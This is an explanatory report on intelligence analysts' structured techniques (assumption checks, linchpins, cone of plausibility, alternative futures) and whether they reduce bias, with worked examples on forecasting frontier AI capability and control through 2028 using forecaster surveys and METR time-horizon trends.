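# Intelligence Techniques for Exploring AI Futures, and Whether They Reduce Bias

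## What the techniques are and why intelligence agencies adopted them

A structured analytic technique is a written, step-by-step procedure that makes an intelligence analyst's reasoning visible so that other people can check it. Many such techniques help analysts decide which explanation best fits the reports they have. A smaller group helps them explore futures that nobody can forecast with confidence. This report covers four of these: the cone of plausibility, alternative futures analysis, what-if analysis and high-impact/low-probability analysis. Intelligence agencies teach them for questions such as whether a foreign government will survive an uprising. They also suit questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.

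Artner, Girven and Bruce, researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, describe the techniques in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* as ways of organising and stimulating thought about intelligence problems. The theory is that an error goes unchallenged if it stays inside an analyst's head. One of the most common techniques is the key assumptions check. Suppose an analyst expects that no country will build AGI before 2035. She writes down the premises behind that judgement, perhaps that progress depends on chips only a few firms can make, and that no government is running a large secret programme. Then she asks whether each premise must hold. A colleague who doubts the conclusion can now point to the premise he rejects.

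### Mindset and the biases

Most of the theory behind the techniques comes from Richards Heuer, a CIA officer. His book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986, drawing on cognitive psychology. Their central idea is the mindset, the settled expectations through which an analyst interprets new evidence. Heuer thought analysts needed mindsets because people face far more information than they can process, and could not process it at all without some preconception of what to expect and what is important. However, mindsets are "quick to form but resistant to change", according to a quotation from the book on Novel Investor, a site of reading notes.

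Heuer illustrated the point with an experiment in which researchers flashed pictures of playing cards on a screen, some with red spades or black hearts. People identified the ordinary cards faster and more accurately than the altered ones. They did better once they knew some cards were altered, but still not as well as with ordinary cards. In the chapter *Keeping an Open Mind*, Heuer compared being stuck in a mindset to writer's block. When he got stuck on a paragraph, his rewrites came out much the same because he kept thinking along the same lines. He argued that because knowing about a mindset is not enough to overcome it, analysts need procedures that make them approach a problem differently.

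Three biases come up most often in connection with the techniques. Anchoring is the tendency to fix on the first important piece of information and adjust only slightly afterwards. An analyst who first heard 2060 as a date for AGI may shift to 2055 on evidence that would lead a newcomer to 2035. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits a preconception and discount the rest. A sceptic may take an AI system's failure on a test as proof that progress has stalled, and its success as proof that the test was too easy. Overconfidence is a mismatch between stated certainty and results, as when events that an analyst calls 90% likely happen only 70% of the time. Artner and colleagues add groupthink, a usually unconscious preference for consensus that discourages dissent. Official inquiries found this fault in the case that changed the agencies' practice.

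### Iraq and the rules that followed

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American and British intelligence agencies told their governments that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but no stockpiles were found. Official inquiries in both countries reported on the failure in July 2004, and the Carnegie Endowment (2004), a Washington think tank, compared them. The US Senate's intelligence committee blamed weak tradecraft (analysts' working methods), poor management, thin intelligence collection, a failure to share information, and "group think". It also found that the agencies already had formal mechanisms for challenging assumptions but had not used them. In Britain, Lord Butler's review judged that some assessments had not fully considered alternative hypotheses and had leaned towards the worst case. PBS (2004) reported that Butler's findings echoed the Senate's, and that Tony Blair,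 the prime minister, "fully accepts" them.

A later review on the CIA's website found that the analysis had relied heavily on information from before late 1998 and on "untested, long-held assumptions", which closely matches the usual description of a mindset. The WMD Commission, the American commission on weapons intelligence, saw no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence. It concluded that their officers had reported what they believed and "were simply wrong". The Carnegie Endowment, however, wanted an examination of the part played by the White House and 10 Downing Street. This disagreement matters for the techniques because listing assumptions can correct faulty reasoning but does little against political pressure. The American reforms were aimed at faulty reasoning.

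In December 2004, Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act*, with separate sections on alternative analysis, analytic integrity and objectivity. Under one provision, now in the U.S. Code as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, official reviewers check whether finished intelligence includes alternative analyses "where appropriate", among other things. The law also made the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) responsible for enforcing standards. ODNI's *Objectivity* dates the first standards to 2007 and their revision to January 2015.

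The result is Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts "must employ reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias". They must state any assumption on which an argument hangs, and explain what follows if it proves wrong. They must assess alternatives, above all when uncertainty is large or when an improbable event would have grave results, and name the signs that would make an alternative more or less likely. The directive also fixes the meaning of the words for probability:

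| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive does not prescribe any particular technique. The report of the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) describes it as setting out the characteristics analysis should have, not how to do the analysis. Strictly speaking, American analysts must show that they have dealt with their biases and considered alternatives, and structured techniques became the accepted way of showing this. Congress reinforced the standards in 2022 by requiring yearly training in them, and amended that requirement in December 2025, according to the U.S. Code.

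British agencies adopted variants of the American approach with less public argument. According to an article on the CIA's website, the Butler review drew far less interest than Lord Hutton's earlier report on the suicide of David Kelly, the weapons expert at the centre of a dispute over the government's use of intelligence.

The standard manual is the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009 edition). Its introduction begins with the "mind-set" challenge, which the agency describes as a mixture of complicated events, incomplete and ambiguous information, and the limits of the human mind. The primer sorts the techniques into three classes. Diagnostic techniques, such as the key assumptions check, expose assumptions and the logic of an argument. Contrarian techniques, such as what-if analysis and high-impact/low-probability analysis, challenge the prevailing view. Imaginative techniques, such as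 alternative futures analysis, help analysts look for new perspectives and other possible outcomes. The cone of plausibility has no entry in the primer, but its purpose fits the imaginative group.

### The four techniques

To build a cone of plausibility, an analyst lists the drivers of an outcome, which are the factors that strongly shape it, and states an assumption about how each will develop. The baseline is the future that follows if every assumption holds. The analyst then varies the assumptions to get other plausible futures, and adds a wild card, which is a future caused by an unlikely and abrupt change in a driver.

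Alternative futures analysis combines the possible states of the most uncertain drivers. For example, AGI might come early or late, and it might belong to one developer or to many. Together these possibilities make four futures, and the analyst describes the world in each.

In what-if analysis, the analyst assumes that an event has already happened, such as a government announcing a working AGI, and explains how it came about. In high-impact/low-probability analysis, the analyst takes an event that most colleagues consider unlikely, describes the effects it would have, and traces the paths that could lead to it.

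| Technique | Starting point | Direction of reasoning | Role of probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone of plausibility | Present drivers, with an assumption about each | Forward from the present | The baseline is the expected course; the others need only be plausible, and the wild card is unlikely | A baseline, several plausible variants and a wild card |
| Alternative futures analysis | The drivers whose course is most uncertain | Forward, by combining the drivers' possible states | Usually none; the analyst treats each future as possible without ranking them | A set of contrasting futures, often four |
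| What-if analysis | An event that the analyst supposes has happened | Backward from the event to the present | Set aside for the length of the exercise | An account of how the event came about, with signs to watch for |
| High-impact/low-probability analysis | An event that analysts judge unlikely but grave | Forward to the consequences, backward to the causes | A low estimate is the reason for choosing the event | The consequences, several paths to the event, and signs for each path |

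Most of these procedures deliberately make little use of probability. An analyst who must say how likely an event is will answer from her existing mindset, and if the answer is "very unlikely", discussion tends to end. Postponing the question lets analysts keep considering the event. The drawback is that a set of futures without probabilities cannot turn out wrong in the way a forecast can.

### Why AGI is a hard subject

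An analyst estimating the chance of a coup can start by counting past coups. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 countries had 40 coups between them over 20 years. That is 40 coups in 2,000 country-years, or 2% per country per year. The rate is crude, but it doesn't depend on the analyst's opinion of any particular general. No such count exists for AGI. An analyst can borrow a rate from nuclear weapons, electricity or earlier predictions about AI, but each gives a different rate, and choosing among them is a matter of opinion. Analysts who define AGI differently may also disagree over whether a given system already qualifies.

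When analysts can't count past cases, they usually extend a trend, which works badly when the subject changes fast or abruptly. *Wildcard scenarios* (2026), an article on the Australian commentary site The Strategist, argues that projecting trends forward does not anticipate shocks, and that planners should study extreme cases as well. The CIA had already faced the problem of speed. *Rethinking “Alternative Analysis” to Address Transnational Threats* (Fishbein and Treverton, 2004), a paper from the agency's Sherman Kent Center, looked for ways to adapt analysts' working culture to complex, fast-moving threats such as terrorism. The Iraq estimates failed because old information went on supporting a conclusion after it had stopped being a guide to the present. An analyst whose picture of AI comes from the systems of two years ago has much the same problem.

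Secrecy is the remaining obstacle. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021) excerpts the textbook by Heuer and Randolph Pherson, which distinguishes secrets, which someone knows and a good source could uncover, from mysteries, which concern the future direction of events and the intentions of the people involved. AGI involves both. The performance of a company's unreleased model and the size of a state's programme are secrets. Whether present methods will lead to AGI is a mystery that no one could resolve by stealing a company's files.

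### Two claims and four tests

The agencies claim that the techniques reduce bias. *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) companion to the CIA's manual, calls them "the best first line of defense" against common cognitive biases. Heuer and Pherson, quoted by Artner and colleagues, reasoned that a technique has "face validity", meaning it looks as though it should work, if it addresses a proven weakness in human thought and appears to overcome it.

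The rival claim is that the techniques formalise priors, the probabilities people assign before seeing new evidence. The analysts choose the drivers, write the assumptions and pick the event, and the procedure itself gives them no new facts. On this view, it organises their opinions without otherwise changing them. Artner and colleagues report a criticism of this kind about one well-known technique for weighing competing hypotheses, that it requires a very large number of judgements based on unstated assumptions.

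Directive 203 calls for methods that "reveal and mitigate" bias. Someone who thinks the techniques only formalise an analyst's prior beliefs can accept that they reveal bias but not that they mitigate it. Revealing bias is still useful, since readers can reject an assumption once it is written down. The disagreement matters because, according to the DIA, the more techniques an analyst uses, the more confidence she will have in her assessments. That confidence is justified if the techniques correct her errors, but if they only record her opinions, they encourage overconfidence, one of the biases they are meant to reduce.

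Four tests can tell the claims apart. One is whether judgements change. Participants privately write down their probabilities before and after the exercise. If the technique only formalises their priors, the probabilities should hardly change. But a change could also come from people drifting towards the view of the most senior person in the room, so a fair test needs a comparison group that spends the same hours in ordinary discussion.

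The more direct test is whether people who used the technique forecast more accurately than people who worked unaided. The few trials so far gave mixed results. The test is hard to apply to AGI, which can arrive at most once and may be years away, so short-range questions about AI have to be used instead. Defenders of scenario methods also object to the test on principle. Heuer and Pherson point out that the agencies use scenarios to outline several futures policymakers may face, not to predict what will happen.

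Another option is to give several teams the same question and evidence, keep them apart, and see whether they develop similar futures. If each team's futures lean towards its initial view, its prior beliefs shaped the results. Agreement means little unless the teams start with different views. For example, American and British agencies both wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

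The last test is whether the finished set includes futures that the analysts had thought unlikely. Before the exercise, they list the futures they expect, with rough probabilities. Someone then checks whether the exercise led them to develop a future they had left out or put below, say, 5%. High-impact/low-probability analysis always passes because it starts with an unlikely event, so the check there is whether the analysts found a path to the event that they had not seen before. Artner and colleagues list whether the techniques lead analysts to such futures as an open question. In their small pilot review, intelligence papers that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes than papers that did not, though analysts who choose to use a technique may already think more broadly.

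## Setting the question, the assumptions and the drivers

Before using any of the four techniques, an analyst needs a clear question, a list of the premises she already accepts and a list of drivers. Many of her opinions enter the exercise as she prepares these. The running example is the question "How could frontier AI capability, and control over it, develop by the end of 2028?" Frontier AI means the most capable systems in existence at the time.

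### Wording the question

The DIA primer warns that a poorly stated question "gives free rein to the analyst's bias", and it describes four common faults. A question can presuppose its answer, as "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" does. It can also contain an assumption, be too broad or be too narrow. All four mistakes are easy to make in questions about AI. "Why is China losing the AI race?" presupposes its answer. "Which company will build AGI first?" assumes that somebody will build it and that a company will do so before a government does. "What is the state of Chinese AI?" is too broad to answer, while "Will OpenAI's next model beat Google's?" is so narrow that a government would learn very little from the answer.

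The primer's remedies take five to ten minutes with practice. The analyst paraphrases the question, widens it, narrows it, reverses it, and asks "why?" several times. Reversing the running question gives "What could stop frontier AI from advancing before the end of 2028?", which brings up accidents, chip shortages and government bans. Asking why anyone wants to know how capable AI will be raises the question of who could use it, so the running question also covers control.

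Its terms still need defining. Capability can mean a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Control can mean who can train, release or shut down the leading systems, how many developers are within six months of the leader, and whether any of them needs a government's permission. Each of these can be checked on 31 December 2028. The question deliberately leaves out the term AGI because forecasters use it to mean very different things.

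### How the definition of AGI moves the date

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on geopolitical questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers.

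The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It gives a median estimate of 80% that most panel members will agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. If AGI does arrive before 2100, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. An 80% chance of arrival, with half of it falling by 2050, makes about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though this is approximate because the two medians may come from different people. A reader who sees only "2050" will think the experts expect AGI sooner than they do.

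Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, sets a much easier test in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Among other things, a single system must do school-leavers' mathematics, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. Requiring a single system prevents a developer from passing by joining several specialised programs together. The median forecast was May 2027 at one point in 2025, and August 2028 by July 2026. A separate question about the "first general AI system" had a median of October 2032.

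| Milestone | Condition | Median date (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One publicly announced system passes a fixed set of tests | August 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, eight-hour software tasks | AI succeeds 80% of the time | 2028 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts), 2037 (public) |
| Metaculus, first general AI | One publicly announced system passes a harder set of tests | October 2032 |
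| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Most panel members agree that AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation; arrival before 2100 | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) |

The chance that AGI arrives before the running question's deadline ranges from slightly above even under the easiest definition to remote under the hardest.

Making a test harder does not always make it better. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the stricter Metaculus definition is too demanding in one way and not demanding enough in another. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind other fields, so it could exclude a system that does remote office work well. But it doesn't cover carrying out long projects or producing new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

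The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tracks a narrower milestone than AGI, the automated coder, which is AI that can take over the coding work at a leading AI company. This milestone suits the running question better because it concerns the part of the economy where AI could speed up its own development. Readers of the group's blog objected in 2026 that companies will hand over coding gradually, so the milestone could fall at any point in the process. One reader suggested watching for the point at which a company's spending on AI approaches its spending on software engineers' salaries. That would be easier to observe than layoffs, which labour laws delay. The same reader complained that the project defines AGI as AI that equals top human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks" without defining "virtually".

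Definitions don't explain all the disagreement. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the Metaculus definition. As 80,000 Hours points out, they answered before ChatGPT appeared, and Metaculus seems to attract people unusually interested in AI. Some forecasters also change definitions between forecasts, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, so a shift in their estimates may not mean they have changed their minds.

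The RAND researchers Mitre and Predd avoid the problem in another way. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, they call the threshold to AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable" and do not forecast a date. They treat AI that matches or exceeds human abilities as a credible possibility because, they explain, dismissing it would leave the United States unprepared if it came. This is a planning assumption, which an analyst adopts because wrongly rejecting it would do too much harm. An analyst who borrows it should not treat it as evidence of how likely AGI is.

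### Linchpins

CIA analysts learned to write down their premises largely because of Douglas MacEachin, who headed the agency's analysis from 1993 to 1996. In his introduction to Heuer's book, former CIA analyst Jack Davis writes that Robert Gates, who held the post in the 1980s, sent back drafts whose judgements lacked support, but analysts had no guidelines for meeting his standards. MacEachin set out to provide guidelines. He spent his weekends reading the directorate's published papers. By his count, about a third of those meant to help policymakers contained no discernible argument for their judgements, and another third contained a flawed one.

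MacEachin's answer was linchpin analysis. The analyst names the drivers of an outcome and, for each one, states the assumption the argument depends on, called a linchpin. If the supply of advanced chips is a driver of who leads in AI, the linchpin might be "Chinese developers will not get enough of them". The analyst then tells policymakers what changes would make a different outcome more likely. MacEachin chose "driver" and "linchpin" to replace "key variable" and "hypothesis" because he thought many CIA officers disliked academic language.

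In his foreword to the book, MacEachin explained why he cared so much about premises. He had often seen analysts agree almost unanimously on a logically valid forecast with plausible premises. The forecast then turned out "dead wrong" because one premise was false. In some cases the false premise was an assumption, drawn from a model rather than from evidence. In 1996–97, nearly all the directorate's managers and analysts took a course that taught the approach. The Iraq estimates followed about five years later, so training alone did not establish the habit of checking premises.

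The key assumptions check turns linchpin analysis into a routine. In the CIA primer's version, the analyst lists the stated and unstated premises behind a judgement and asks whether each would hold under all conditions. She then keeps only the premises the judgement depends on and notes what information would undermine them.

### Checking the case for a lasting American lead

The judgement that the leading US companies will keep a lead of at least three months over developers in other countries through 2028 depends on at least six premises.

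Measuring a lead in months assumes that a gap in capability can be converted into time. When the Forecasting Research Institute ran its 2026 survey, it gave 1.5 hours as the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success. Suppose, for illustration, that the best foreign model managed 45 minutes, one doubling behind. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that task length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, which would make the lead about four months. The institute's experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling roughly every seven months and so a seven-month lead. The assumption fails if the pace changes sharply, or if the tests become too easy to separate the best models.

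The judgement also depends on software tasks being a fair sample of AI's abilities. The institute's own panel gives reason to doubt this, since the median expert expected eight-hour software tasks by 2030 but AGI only in 2050. These experts evidently think a system could be very good at software long before it is good at everything else. If a country trailed on software but led in robots or military uses, the assumption would be false, even if every published software test showed an American lead.

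The analyst must also assume that published results show what developers actually have, which is a weak assumption. The Metaculus questions, for instance, count only publicly announced systems, so their 2026 dates are dates of announcement. If an American company kept its best model for internal use, the American lead would look smaller than it is, and a secret government programme abroad would make it look larger.

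Another premise is that AI does not suddenly speed up one developer's research. As the dispute over the automated coder shows, such a change would be hard to notice in time, because companies need not disclose how much of their coding AI does. If an American company's research sped up first, its lead could grow from months to years, and the judgement would prove too cautious. If a foreign company's did, the American lead could disappear.

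The chip premise is that rivals cannot get enough computing power. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. Looser rules, smuggling, better Chinese chips, or training methods that need fewer chips would break this premise. To test it, an analyst would need an estimate of the computing power Chinese developers actually have, because the existence of the rules is not evidence that they work.

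Finally, the judgement depends on American methods spreading slowly. The best-known test case suggests a lead of only a few months. In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a similar model that anyone could download. DeepSeek reported that R1's scores on mathematics and coding were similar to o1's. By late 2026 this evidence was well over a year old, and without a comparison from the current year the analyst should mark the premise as unsupported. The premise would fail immediately if someone stole the files of a leading model.

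The exercise should change how confidently she states the judgement. Suppose the judgement needs all six premises, she gives each a 90% chance of holding, and they are independent. The chance that all six hold is then 0.9⁶, or about 53%. In the language of Directive 203, a judgement that felt "very likely" becomes a "roughly even chance". In practice the premises are linked, since loose export rules would also help methods to spread. Linked premises tend to hold or fail together, which raises the figure. She could improve the judgement by naming its weakest premises: "On published software tests, US companies will probably stay at least three months ahead, unless rivals obtain far more chips or copy a leading model."

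However, the 90% figures are her own opinions, and the check has not shown that any of the six premises is right.

### Why one check is not enough

The Iraq analysts could have done this exercise in 1998 and still been wrong by 2003. Fishbein and Treverton (2004) argue in *Making Sense of Transnational Threats*, the longer version of their paper on alternative analysis, that one-off checks suit slow subjects with a limited range of outcomes, such as a rival state's military strength. By contrast, terrorist networks and arms smugglers are less constrained by rules and precedent, change direction quickly, and react to whatever their opponents do. The CIA primer likewise describes groups that "adapt and transform themselves faster than those who seek to monitor" them.

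AI shares some of these features. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, it grows six- to eightfold in a year, so an assumption about what AI can't do may no longer hold by the annual review. Forecasts also affect the outcome. If officials warn that China will catch up in 2027, Congress may tighten chip controls, and the forecast may fail because people believed it. Fishbein and Treverton call such predictions "self-negating prophecies".

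The comparison has limits. Discussion at the workshops behind their paper centred on terrorism, but the leading AI developers are large companies with known addresses and enormous data centres, so analysts can study them much as they study states. The paper's advice fits best where AI spreads, for instance among the many small groups that can download and modify a model.

Fishbein and Treverton recommend that analysts make a habit of regular, brief exercises, tied to incoming information, in which they look for ways they could be wrong. As a reason to doubt that a single good paper is enough, they cite a report from early 1941 in which senior US Navy officers explored a torpedo attack by carrier aircraft. Other officials read it with interest and then shelved it, and it seems to have had no influence in the days before Pearl Harbor. An analyst studying the American lead in AI might reopen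 her six premises every quarter, and also whenever a foreign developer releases a leading model or Washington changes its chip rules. Fishbein and Treverton admit that nobody can confidently promise that such exercises would produce better warnings.

### Finding and ranking the drivers

Drivers usually come from a group discussion. The College of Policing's *Analytical techniques*, guidance for British police analysts, recommends this method for finding the drivers for a cone of plausibility. Participants offer ideas freely, then a facilitator helps them sort the ideas into themes and remove any that are duplicate or irrelevant. Sorting sometimes produces further ideas, which the group should keep.

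A group working on the running question might end up with twenty drivers, too many for any of the techniques. A common way to shorten the list is to score each driver for importance and uncertainty, then keep those that score high on both, since these make the futures differ. Important drivers with a predictable course go into every future as background.

Scoring can remove the most contested driver without anyone intending it, even though the method looks neutral. In this invented example, two analysts score five drivers from 1 to 5, and the facilitator multiplies importance by uncertainty.

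| Driver | Analyst A | Analyst B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power available to developers | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 14 |
| Government control over developers | 4 × 4 = 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 14 |
| Spread of models and methods across borders | 3 × 4 = 12 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 12 |
| Investment in AI | 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 9 |
| Automation of AI research | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 |

Both analysts consider the automation of AI research extremely important, but it ranks last because they both give it a low uncertainty score. Analyst A does so because she is 90% sure that AI will do most AI research by the end of 2028, and Analyst B because he is 90% sure that it won't. Each has scored their own confidence, so their opposite views look like agreement. If the group builds its futures from the top two drivers, those futures won't cover the issue on which the analysts disagree.

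The remedy is to ask for probabilities before anyone discusses the scores. A's 90% and B's 10% differ by 80 percentage points, and the facilitator can move any driver with a large gap to the top of the list. This does not help when everyone shares a mistaken view. If both analysts thought automation was 5% likely, the gap would be zero and the driver would still drop off the list, so a like-minded group also needs an outsider to score the list.

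### Errors that show at this stage

Drivers often overlap, and a group can notice this before the analysis begins. Investment and computing power, for instance, are linked because developers spend much of their money on chips. A group that treats them as independent will give too much weight to futures in which investment is high but computing power stays scarce. The group should either merge the two or redefine one of them, for example as "chips that export rules allow Chinese companies to buy".

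Other items on the list are outcomes. "American leadership in AI" is part of the answer to the running question, so using it as a driver means assuming the answer. "An AI arms race" has the same fault if it only means that several countries are developing AI quickly. An analyst can test a driver by checking whether they could describe its course without already knowing who controls frontier AI in 2028, which they could do for export rules but not for American leadership.

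A fixed menu of answers can do similar damage. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to choose among three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid). A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that nobody could answer "none of these". Such a menu excludes futures in which, for instance, AI advances rapidly in software and hardly at all elsewhere. The institute also revised its report because of an error involving a question about what panel members would later judge, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. A panel's judgement that progress was rapid could be wrong, so the chance of that judgement is not the same as the chance of rapid progress.

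The worst fault a question can have is that nobody could ever resolve it. "Will AI truly understand the world by 2028?" has no agreed test, so every participant can claim to have been right. "Will AI match people at virtually all cognitive tasks?" is only slightly better. The analyst can repair such a question by naming a date, a source of evidence and a judge. The institute's AGI question makes a majority of its panel the judge, which guarantees an answer but allows the experts' idea of AGI to change before they give it. A time horizon measured by a named organisation is less open to shifting opinion, though it covers far less of what people mean by AGI.

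## Building a cone of plausibility for AI progress

An analyst with a clear question and a short list of drivers can build a cone of plausibility by projecting a baseline from assumptions about the drivers and then varying them. The version that American military officers learned around 1990 had no baseline.

### From the Army War College to British intelligence

The usual account credits the cone of plausibility to Charles Taylor, a futurist at the US Army War College, and dates it to 1988 (see, for example, the Attention Deficit Disorder Prosthetic Memory Program's page *The cone of plausibility*). Taylor's notes in *Creating Strategic Visions* (1990) support the date. They list his talks on the cone, beginning with one to the World Future Society in Salzburg in 1988. Other futurists drew similar pictures without knowing his. On his blog, The Voroscope (2017), Joseph Voros traces the "futures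 cone", a popular diagram in the field, to a 1994 work by Hancock and Bezold. He learned only later that Taylor had used a cone before them.

Taylor taught the technique in a 30-hour elective course. Each officer chose one current trend, researched it for several weeks, and projected its consequences step by step 15 years ahead. The rest of the class then criticised the projection. Taylor drew the cone with its point at the present and its mouth in the future. He added a second cone opening into the past so that students would also trace trends back to their origins. Four driving trends (technological, political, economic and sociological) ran through the forward cone, and each produced a different future. He placed wild cards outside this cone. These were events, such as a major war or a worldwide depression, that would overwhelm most other influences.

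He admitted he could not measure whether the course worked. He wrote that nobody can predict 15 or 20 years ahead except by chance, so no answer was right or wrong. He raised the possibility of comparing the essays students wrote on entering the course with those they wrote at the end, which would be a simple before-and-after test without a comparison group.

Taylor also didn't expect the cone to deal with bias. For that, he used a separate exercise in which students ranked the habits that blocked their thinking. He believed people were unlikely to forget such a habit once they had recognised it. British police guidance now takes Heuer's view that awareness is not enough. The College of Policing's *Intelligence management APP* (2025) says only that structured techniques reduce bias "to some extent".

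The cone became part of ordinary training in Britain. The standard handbook is the Ministry of Defence's *Quick Wins for Busy Analysts*, which Dhami et al. (2019) date to 2013. The College of Policing presents the cone as a technique for a group or a single analyst and refers readers to the handbook for detail. Its *Intelligence management references* (2013) also lists a guidance note on the cone. The College credits these guides to Defence Intelligence, the ministry's intelligence arm, and to the Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis, the office responsible for analysts' standards across government.

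### The steps

Mandeep Dhami of Middlesex University in London and Dilek Önkal, then at Bilkent University in Turkey, set out the steps in a 2015 presentation on research that the British government helped fund. Their example was what would happen to the UK by 2020 if it left the European Union in 2017.

They chose five drivers and wrote one assumption for each: trade with the EU, trade with other countries, immigration, world influence and economic regulation. For instance, they assumed that trade with the EU would shrink and cost more, while trade with other countries would gradually grow. Together the assumptions gave the baseline, in which the economy weakens a little and Britain's influence drops. They then changed the trade assumptions to get two alternatives. In the better one, Britain gets a free trade deal with the EU and prospers. In the worse one, it has too little power to make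 good deals with anyone. In the wild card, Scotland leaves the UK, takes its oil and rejoins the EU.

In their example, Dhami and Önkal assumed that immigration would fall significantly, and it falls in the baseline and in both alternatives, which differ only over whether the fall helps or hurts. Britain left the EU in January 2020, and net migration then rose to record levels, above 900,000 in the year to mid-2023. The example was a teaching aid with an earlier end date, so it is unfair to call it a failed forecast, but it shows how the technique can leave an assumption untested. If nobody alters an assumption, it appears in every future, and a reader of the finished cone has no reason to think it was uncertain.

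### The starting point for AI

For the capability half of the running question, the analyst needs a quantity with a trend. The best available is the time horizon measured by METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a time horizon of about 12 hours, at a 50% success rate, for Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic released in February 2026.

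To get such a figure, METR paid skilled people to attempt each task, with bonuses for speed or success, and stopped them after eight hours. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the original study, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. METR then gives the same tasks to a model, fits a curve of its success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

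The method is weakest for long tasks, which now matter most. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update to the measure, has 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. METR measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the model before Opus 4.6, the upper end of the margin of error was 2.3 times the central estimate. Passing a test also doesn't mean that the work is usable. According to the research summary, human maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed SWE-bench, a coding benchmark.

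In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The analyst can't project from this newer measurement because it is a lower bound, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The projection therefore starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and runs for 24 months.

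### One trend, several projections

If the time horizon doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it is 12 × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours. The figures in the right-hand columns below are calculated from that formula, with *t* = 730 days and a working month of 167 hours. They are not forecasts by the organisations named.

| Doubling time | Who states it | Doublings in 24 months | Horizon in February 2028 | Date when the horizon reaches one working month |
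|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | METR's original study ("roughly seven months") | 3.5 | about 140 hours (3.5 working weeks) | April 2028 |
| 4 months | AI Futures Project (4 to 4.5 months) | 6.0 | about 770 hours (4.6 working months) | May 2027 |
| 89 days | METR, January 2026, for models since 2024 | 8.2 | about 3,500 hours (21 working months) | January 2027 |

The highest projection is 25 times the lowest. The uncertainty in the starting point is small by comparison. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 24 hours, every projection would double, which is about the same effect that changing the doubling time has within a few months.

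The spread looks much smaller when expressed as dates. At all three rates, AI reaches month-long tasks between January 2027 and April 2028, a gap of 15 months. The analyst should show both dates and hours, because an official who sees only the dates might conclude that the experts largely agree, and one who sees only the hours might conclude that nobody knows anything.

Most of the disagreement comes from which years analysts count. In its January 2026 update, METR gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Starting from the same 12-hour time horizon, these rates give about 160, 570 and 3,500 hours after two years. An analyst who thinks something changed in 2024 will start the trend there, and one who thinks the recent speedup is a fluctuation will start it in 2019. METR's data can't show which of them is right about 2027.

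Taylor's backward cone offers a partial check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 50 minutes. If an analyst had extended that figure over the 346 days to the release of Opus 4.6, doubling every 207 days would have given about 2.7 hours, every four months about 6 hours, and every 89 days about 12 hours, which is what METR found for Opus 4.6. The 89-day rate fits by far the best, but this is not a fully independent test, because METR calculated that rate partly from models released in that same year.

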